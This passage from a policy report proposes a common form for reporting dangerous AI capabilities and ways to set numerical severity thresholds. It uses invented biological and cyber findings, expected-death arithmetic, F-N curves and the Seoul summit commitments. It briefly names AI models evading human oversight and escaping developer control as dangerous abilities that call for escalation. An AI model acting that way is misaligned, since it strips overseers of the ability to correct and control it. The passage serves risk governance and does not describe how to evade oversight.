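The report has no field for "high" or "critical". Readers can work out the expected deaths from fields 9 and 10, and anyone who wants a label can add it afterwards. A finding may need several records. NIST points out that a criminal group and a state might use automated flaw-finding in different ways, so an evaluator would fill in fields 4 to 10 separately for each actor.

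### Two invented findings

Model A helps with laboratory biology, and Model B breaks into computer networks. All the figures are invented. The ease and scale figures are averages, measured with safeguards off against the fixed baseline.

| Field | Model A, biological | Model B, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and version | Test version of 3 March | Test version of 20 May |
| 2. Tester and access | Outside evaluator, eight weeks, no view of training data; one tester left the developer last year | Government institute, three weeks, no known ties |
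| 3. Safeguards | Off; with filters on, the model refused 90% of the same requests | Off; with filters on, 2 of 40 attacks worked |
| 4. Actor helped | Biology graduates working alone | Criminal groups with little technical skill |
| 5. Baseline | Web without AI; best public model | Hacking tools of 2021; best public model |
| 6. Result | 27 of 150 people (18%) finished harmless stand-in laboratory tasks; range 13–25% | Took over 18 of 40 simulated hospital networks (45%); range 31–60% |
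| 7. Uplift | 10 points over the web (range 2 to 18); 4 points over the public model (−4 to 12) | 40 points over the old tools (23 to 57); 30 points over the public model (11 to 49) |
| 8. Steps still needed | Obtaining materials, production, release | Choosing victims, avoiding live monitoring, collecting payment |
| 9. Ease and scale | 0.01 more attempts a year, of which one in five would succeed | 20 more successful attacks a year |
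| 10. Harm if it succeeds | 2,500 deaths on average; range 100–10,000 | $5 million and 0.1 deaths on average; up to $500 million |
| 11. Defensive value | Moderate: vaccine laboratories save time | High: hospitals can find the same weaknesses first |
| 12. Time until others have it | 6–18 months | 3–6 months |
| 13. Confidence | Moderate for uplift over the web, low for attempts and deaths | High for the test result, low for deaths |
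| 14. Action requested | Keep the filters on, run a larger trial, warn DNA synthesis companies | Delay release by 60 days and give software makers access now |

Model A adds 0.01 × 0.2 × 2,500 = 5 expected deaths a year. Model B adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 expected deaths and 20 × $5 million = $100 million in losses.

Compared with the second baseline, the best public model, Model A adds only 4 of its 10 points of uplift and Model B adds 30 of its 40. If attacks rise in proportion to uplift, Model A itself accounts for 2 of its 5 expected deaths, and Model B accounts for 1.5 expected deaths and $75 million. The gap in expected deaths shrinks from 3 to 0.5, and the results of Model A's trial are also consistent with it adding nothing to the public model.

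A coordinator should probably deal with Model B first, although it has fewer expected deaths. Competitors may have the same ability in three months, and software makers can use that time to fix flaws, but a severity label would not show either fact.

### What belongs in an annex

Some fields need further detail that makes sense in only one domain. A short annex for each could hold it:

| Common field | Biological annex | Cyber annex |
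|---|---|---|
| Result | Written answers or hands-on work | Whether anyone was defending the test network |
| Steps still needed | Laboratory skill, equipment, controlled materials | Access to the target, and whether the flaws are already public |
| Ease and scale | Skilled labour needed for each attempt | Whether one attack can be copied to many targets |
| Harm if it succeeds | Whether the agent spreads between people, and what treatments exist | How many systems are exposed, and which services depend on them |
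| Action requested | Time to improve DNA screening or produce a vaccine | Time to write and install a fix |

Laboratory skill needs its own entry because written tests can miss it, as the contrast between Anthropic's trial of written plans and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests. NIST's draft adds that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything a model can do.

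Patch time, the time it takes to fix a flaw and install the fix, determines how much a delay achieves. Suppose Model B's tests exposed flaws in hospital software. The makers need 10 days to write the fixes, and hospitals then update half the remaining systems every 30 days. When a 60-day delay ends, hospitals have had 50 days to update, so 0.5^(50/30) ≈ 31% of systems are still vulnerable. After 90 days, about 16% are. The institute that tested Model B might therefore ask for 90 days instead of 60, but extending the delay much further would add less protection, because by then other groups may have a similar model.

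Annexes would also make the form easier to maintain, because specialists could revise the cyber annex without changing the biological one or the shared fields.

### How far existing templates agree

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has already created a common form for AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 criteria from four existing frameworks and selected 29, ten of which appeared in at least three of the frameworks. They chose the other 19 because they considered the information essential.

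Three of the four frameworks were the OECD's own, so the overlap is weak evidence that organisations agree. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, approved the paper in December 2024, which is better evidence of agreement.

Seven of the criteria are compulsory: the title, a description, the AI system's role, the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Reporters choose the severity from a list of words that runs from "hazard" to "disaster", but the number of deaths is optional. Model A has hurt nobody, so it would probably count as a "serious hazard" at most, however many people it put at risk. A capability report should instead make the severity word optional and the estimate of deaths compulsory, with "no estimate possible" as a permitted answer.

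The OECD's short compulsory list is worth copying for urgent warnings. An evaluator could immediately send fields 1 to 4, the result and the requested action, then complete the other fields within a few weeks.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also proposes a standard set of components for mandatory incident reports. The same components would inform voluntary reports and reports from the public.

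One template can also serve laws with different requirements. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a single standard for reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. It covers models that companies use internally, sometimes well before the public hears of them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The guide is a think tank's proposal, and regulators could still ask for something else.

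AEF-1 is the closest of these templates to a capability report, and criticism of it shows that the wording of each question matters. One item on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that METR answered "No" for an assessment of Anthropic although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company. The answer was accurate only because the question was too narrow. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Field 2 should cover a similar period and include any job offers or discussions.

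There is less agreement on what test results mean. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that, before testing, evaluators define precisely what they want to measure. ISED Canada also wants them to explain why they developed a test and in which contexts its results apply. But the network's guidance excludes the interpretation of results and uplift studies. The network's ten members have therefore agreed on much of what belongs in field 6 but little of what belongs in fields 7 to 14.

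### One form for very different tests

Biological and cyber tests have little in common, so a shared form could hide important differences. UK AISI says templates could be useful, but that evaluators may need a wide range of tests. It leaves open how flexible a template should be.

Evaluators can run different tests, but on the form they must all report what they found and what it means for the same set of questions. NIST took this approach in its draft, which applies the same seven objectives to every kind of misuse and has separate appendices for chemical and biological risks and for cyber risks.

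The objection still holds for comparing scores. Model B's 45% and Model A's 18% measure different things, so ranking the models by field 6 would not show which is more dangerous. Only the later fields, on attempts, deaths and money, use common units, and they are the least certain. Leaving them out would avoid some bad estimates but would give the reader no sound way to compare the findings.

Recipients may also want the same information for conflicting purposes. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined incident reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report incidents. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it has NASA run a voluntary reporting system, since NASA can't punish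 them and can guarantee anonymity.

AI developers could likewise send early warnings to a body that has no power to fine them, and compulsory reports to a regulator. Both could use the same fields, so staff would have to learn only one form.

### Secrets and hazards

A complete report could help an attacker or a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both risks as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

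Most of the fourteen fields can be completed without including a laboratory protocol or a training method. Field 8 is the most hazardous, because an attacker could use a detailed list of the remaining steps to decide what to work on next. The public version could include only a statement that important steps remain. Field 14 also needs care if it names software that nobody has fixed yet. The annexes would mostly go to people who can act on them. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly propose that developers report signs of insider threats to regulators in confidence.

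Someone must also decide what counts as hazardous, and a developer might be tempted to call anything embarrassing hazardous. SecureBio uses a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. A common standard could require a similar outside check.

When a reporter withholds material, the public version should state why, who has seen it and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nearly meets this standard. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

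METR was also able to publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned this without seeing the confidential data.

They still can't check METR's reasoning, and no form can change that. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same access would therefore be more useful than a slightly longer public version. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to admit several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions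 differ. Field 13 is for recording those differences, even when the evidence behind them stays secret.

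## How a number for each level could be agreed

Defining "high" as a single number, such as 1,000 expected deaths, would prevent one reader from taking it to mean 10 and another 1,000. The definition would still be too vague to apply without a rule for counting the deaths, because raters can count them in several ways and get very different totals.

### What an anchor must specify

Suppose a new model could help someone start an outbreak that would kill 20,000 people on average. The yearly chance of such an attack is 1% with the models already public, and would be 0.2% without generative AI. It would rise to 1.02% if the developer released the new model with safeguards, and to 1.4% without them. Suppose a standard defines low severity as fewer than 10 expected deaths, medium as 10 to 100, high as 100 to 1,000, and critical as 1,000 or more.

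| What the rater counts | Calculation | Expected deaths | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths the new model adds in one year, safeguards on | (1.02% − 1%) × 20,000 | 4 | Low |
| Deaths the new model adds in one year, safeguards off | (1.4% − 1%) × 20,000 | 80 | Medium |
| Deaths all AI models add in one year, safeguards off | (1.4% − 0.2%) × 20,000 | 240 | High |
| Deaths all AI models add in five years, safeguards off | 5 × 240 | 1,200 | Critical |

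A rater who thought the definition meant the toll of a single incident would ignore the probabilities, enter 20,000 and also choose critical. All these raters accept the same evidence.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the limits that regulators set in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. Their findings and the example above suggest that an anchor for AI must specify:

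- the kind of harm, such as deaths
- the period
- whether safeguards are on or off
- the baseline
- whether it covers one model or all of them
- whether it applies to one incident or to the total
- where the harm must occur
- how directly the model must have caused it

The right period for a limit depends on the activity. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside that period. A standard could avoid this by averaging the expected deaths per year over the five years after release.

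A limit that covers more sources of risk has to be higher to allow the same total risk. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. With AI, it is easy to set a limit per model without accounting for the number of models. A limit of 100 expected deaths per model permits 1,000 if ten models reach it.

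The limit also needs rules for which harms count, based on where they happen and what caused them. The US nuclear industry counts deaths within 50 miles of a plant for its limit on group risk, but an AI model's users may be anywhere, so the limit for AI probably has to be worldwide. At a minimum, a harm should count only if it would not have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest further restricting the limit to direct effects, which would include an attack by a user but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

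They also want companies to report any increase over the baseline in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose one model is certain to cause ten deaths a year, and another creates a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Both add ten expected deaths a year. After ten years, the first model would have killed 100 people, and anyone could check the estimate against the count. The second would almost certainly have killed nobody, so an analyst who had underestimated its risk a hundredfold would appear as accurate as one who had estimated it correctly.

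Safety regulators show this difference with an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of events that kill at least N people against N. The first model's curve stops at ten deaths, while the second's is very low but extends to a million.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed one in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under this limit, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 has a similar casualty figure but no frequency, so HSE's criterion gives an idea of what a frequency limit might look like.

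HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for inspectors of chemical sites, extends the criterion to other death tolls. Under its rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Under the Dutch nuclear industry's limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, it must be a hundred times as rare. The figures below for a million deaths extend both rules far beyond the accidents they were meant for.

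| Deaths in one event | HSE's line, maximum per year | Dutch nuclear limit, maximum per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |

On HSE's line, the two models are equally bad, because each exceeds its limit by a factor of 1,000. On the Dutch line, the model that is certain to kill ten people exceeds its limit by a factor of 100,000, and the model that might kill a million does so by a factor of 10 billion. Whether the average is enough therefore depends on the slope of the line.

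Regulators disagree about the slope. The Dutch rule gives extra weight to large accidents. HSE prefers to judge a site by expected deaths, because researchers had questioned that extra weight. There is a good case for some extra weight for AI, because one enormous attack would be so hard to recover from. But a steep line makes the result depend mostly on the largest death tolls, for which there is the least evidence.

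Copying a number from another industry would still leave the question of which industry to copy, because their limits differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Limits on the risk to any one person vary much less, and many regulators use one in a million a year.

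HSE's criterion also applies to one industrial site at a time. If a country had 1,000 sites exactly at the limit, it could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths about every five years. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A chatbot with users worldwide differs from an industrial site at least as much as those risks do.

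The comparison is still a useful check on how much risk AI companies might be accepting. HSE's line limits accidents that kill 10,000 people to a frequency of one in a million a year. Righetti's hypothetical model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic at least that deadly by about 0.9 percentage points, 9,000 times HSE's limit. A government might accept a higher limit for AI because of its benefits, but it would have to justify a very large difference.

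### The price of a death

A scale that gives the same label to a number of deaths and a sum of money sets an exchange rate between them, whether or not its designers meant to. Dividing the money by the deaths gives the implied price of one death:

| Scale or law | Deaths | Money | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT harm scale, start of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| MIT harm scale, start of level 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
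| UK register, top of level 1 | 8 | £10 million | £1.25 million |
| UK register, top of level 4 | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53, New York's amended law and OpenAI's governance framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Thousands", say 2,000 | "Hundreds of billions", say $200 billion | $100 million |

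The highest price per death is 1,000 times the lowest. The state laws count serious injuries together with deaths, so their price per death is less clear than it appears in the table.

Governments put a value on preventing a death when they decide how much to spend on safety. The US figure that Righetti uses is about $8.75 million, and HSE's guidance gives about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Each sum is for reducing a small risk to many people by enough to prevent one death on average, not for saving a known person. HSE also expects companies to spend more than the benefit is worth when a risk is close to intolerable. Its guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit, which would be about £16.5 million per death prevented.

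Most of the implied prices are within a factor of about ten of these official values, but the price implied by the top level of the MIT scale is far lower. That level treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, whereas at $8.75 million per death it would be equivalent to about 11,000.

The dollar value placed on a death can change which finding an official deals with first. In the two invented reports compared earlier, the biological model adds 5 expected deaths a year, while the cyber model adds 2 expected deaths and $100 million in losses. At California's $20 million per death, the losses count as 5 more deaths, so the cyber model scores 7 and ranks first. At the $100 million per death implied by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they count as only 1, so the cyber model scores 3 and ranks second.

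### Putting other harms on the same scale

Koessler and colleagues argue that if limits for cyber and biological risks use the same units, society can set them at the same level and divide its safety effort consistently. Without a common unit, a company might spend heavily to prevent a small risk in one field while neglecting a larger risk in another.

Injuries are the easiest harm to add, because a standard could count each one as a fraction of a death. The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so the invented attack with 8 deaths and 60 serious injuries scored 68. If ten serious injuries counted as one death, it would score 14. No weight is obviously correct, and HSE notes that there are no generally agreed weights even for comparing deaths, such as a child's and an elderly person's.

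Loss of control over an AI model is harder to include, because it describes how harm might come about rather than how much. A model that escapes its developer's control might do no harm or might contribute to a disaster. An analyst could in principle estimate the probability of each outcome and add up the expected deaths, but there is so little evidence that a separate rule is better. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested require immediate escalation for loss of control, without using the severity scale, and a common standard could do the same.

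Many people object to any common unit. Some say that certain harms don't translate into one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the difficulty of expressing harms to fundamental rights as risks. Others say that a single number hides the values behind it. For example, an official who saw only the cyber model's score of 7 would not know that most of it came from financial losses. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in a 2025 Paris discussion organised by the OECD and UK AISI raised the same objection to numerical limits on risk.

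The objections are strong enough that a capability report should list deaths, serious injuries and financial losses separately, but the standard still needs an exchange rate between them. If "high" triggers the same response for 100 deaths as for a $1 billion loss, then one death counts the same as a $10 million loss. The body that writes the standard should publish that figure so that people can object to it.

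### Procedures that would help raters agree

Each severity level could cover a tenfold range of expected deaths, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. Much narrower bands would suggest more precision than anyone has. In Righetti's study, the reviewers' ranges for expected deaths from bioterrorism spanned a factor of about 1,000, or three tenfold bands. Much wider bands would hide important differences, as level 4 of the MIT scale does.

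Raters using tenfold bands would still often disagree at the boundaries. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, two that differ by a factor of three will fall into different bands about 48% of the time, because log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48. With hundredfold bands, the figure would still be 24%. Raters should therefore always print the estimate beside the label, so that readers can see whether two different labels reflect estimates of 90 and 110 or of 11 and 900.

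Before rating a new finding, all raters could score the same set of reference cases. Some cases should be invented, with the probability and death toll supplied. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people gives 50 expected deaths a year, so a rater who puts it in the band for 100 to 1,000 has misunderstood the scale. Other cases should be real findings with incomplete evidence, so that raters have to estimate the probability and death toll themselves. Disagreement about those cases would show how far raters differ once they understand the definitions.

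The evidence for reference cases is indirect. Gale and colleagues' study used invented patients and showed that many staff applied the labels inconsistently, so a similar exercise can identify such raters. It may not make them more consistent, since CVSS users who had taken training courses scored no better than others. Consulting the documentation while scoring was more promising, so reference cases would probably work best if raters could see them while scoring, as with the descriptions of typical people in the five-level system for reoffending.

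A standards body could obtain the estimates through structured expert judgement, such as a Delphi study like the one on 24 AI risks. Experts would estimate each input separately and in private, giving a range and their reasons, before seeing anyone else's answers. This private round would reveal disagreement that a joint statement can hide, as the phrase "serious possibility" did for Sherman Kent's board. It would also prevent other people's figures from influencing the first answers, which Righetti's study did not do.

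Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. No single person could then control the total, which would help prevent experts from working backwards from the answer they want.

None of this guarantees accurate estimates, because there are too few AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties to check them against. The body could partly test its experts with questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many ransomware attacks hospitals will report next quarter. It could then give more weight to those who forecast well, though skill at forecasting common crimes may not carry over to rare ones.

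Whoever runs the standard should also publish how often raters agree. Two people could independently rate a sample of findings each year, and the report would give the share they put in the same band and the share they put more than one band apart. The CVSS studies are the best argument for doing this, because they identified the questions that caused disagreement, which a single overall agreement score would not have done. Raters split about 60 to 40 on scope, for example, and version 4.0 no longer asks about it.

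Finally, the standard needs a date for its next revision. The participants in Paris wanted companies and governments to reassess their thresholds regularly as the range of possible harms changes. An AI standard could update its baselines, reference cases and dollar figures every two years but keep the bands for deaths fixed, as the astronomers did with the boundaries of the Torino scale.

### Who should choose the numbers

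Companies have the most information about their models, but also the most to gain from a high limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set limits, because most of the people who would suffer from an attack are neither the company's customers nor its owners.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that conflicts of interest could distort the process, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds a threshold. But they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold, which is the hardest part of choosing a number.

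The survey may overstate support for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied they were.

The history of HSE's criterion suggests a practical way to divide the work, in which technical staff estimate the risk and elected politicians decide whether it is acceptable. The criterion came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Analysts estimated the danger to the people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE later used that decision to set a general criterion.

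A government could do the same with AI. Ministers might find it easier to decide publicly whether one well-described model is acceptable, given its estimated risks and benefits, than to choose a number of deaths in the abstract. A standards body could then turn that decision into a limit for later models. The first decision would need careful review, because any mistake would carry over to every later model.

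A government can set conditions only for its own market, but a model released there can help attackers anywhere. People abroad will therefore bear part of the risk without a say in the decision.

### What came of the Seoul commitment

Governments have already promised to try to agree on shared thresholds. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative signed a statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories planned to identify the thresholds at which AI risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They named two kinds of dangerous ability: helping non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

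The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. But the wording did not commit any country to a number, or even to using deaths as the unit.

Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks from their own models. The promise let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of estimated harm, and the largest developers did so in their safety frameworks. The companies produced their own thresholds rather than a shared set.

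Before the French summit in February 2025, *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank CFG, proposed that governments take a modest first step by agreeing that international standards were needed and beginning with interim thresholds in words. But France had made innovation and investment the summit's main themes. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that discussions of company safety frameworks took place in hotels away from the main venue. The final statement was more modest than those of the earlier summits, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom supported it, according to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade.

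The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a discussion of thresholds that the OECD and UK AISI organised as part of a satellite conference. Participants included AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some doubted that precise limits on risk could work for a technology so new and general. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss limits. The meeting ended with a list of open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

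More than a year later, in April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues said it was still an open problem how to define acceptable risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harm. Governments returned to the subject in November 2026, acknowledging in a joint declaration that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). That is a good reason to share thresholds, but the signatories would still have to choose them.
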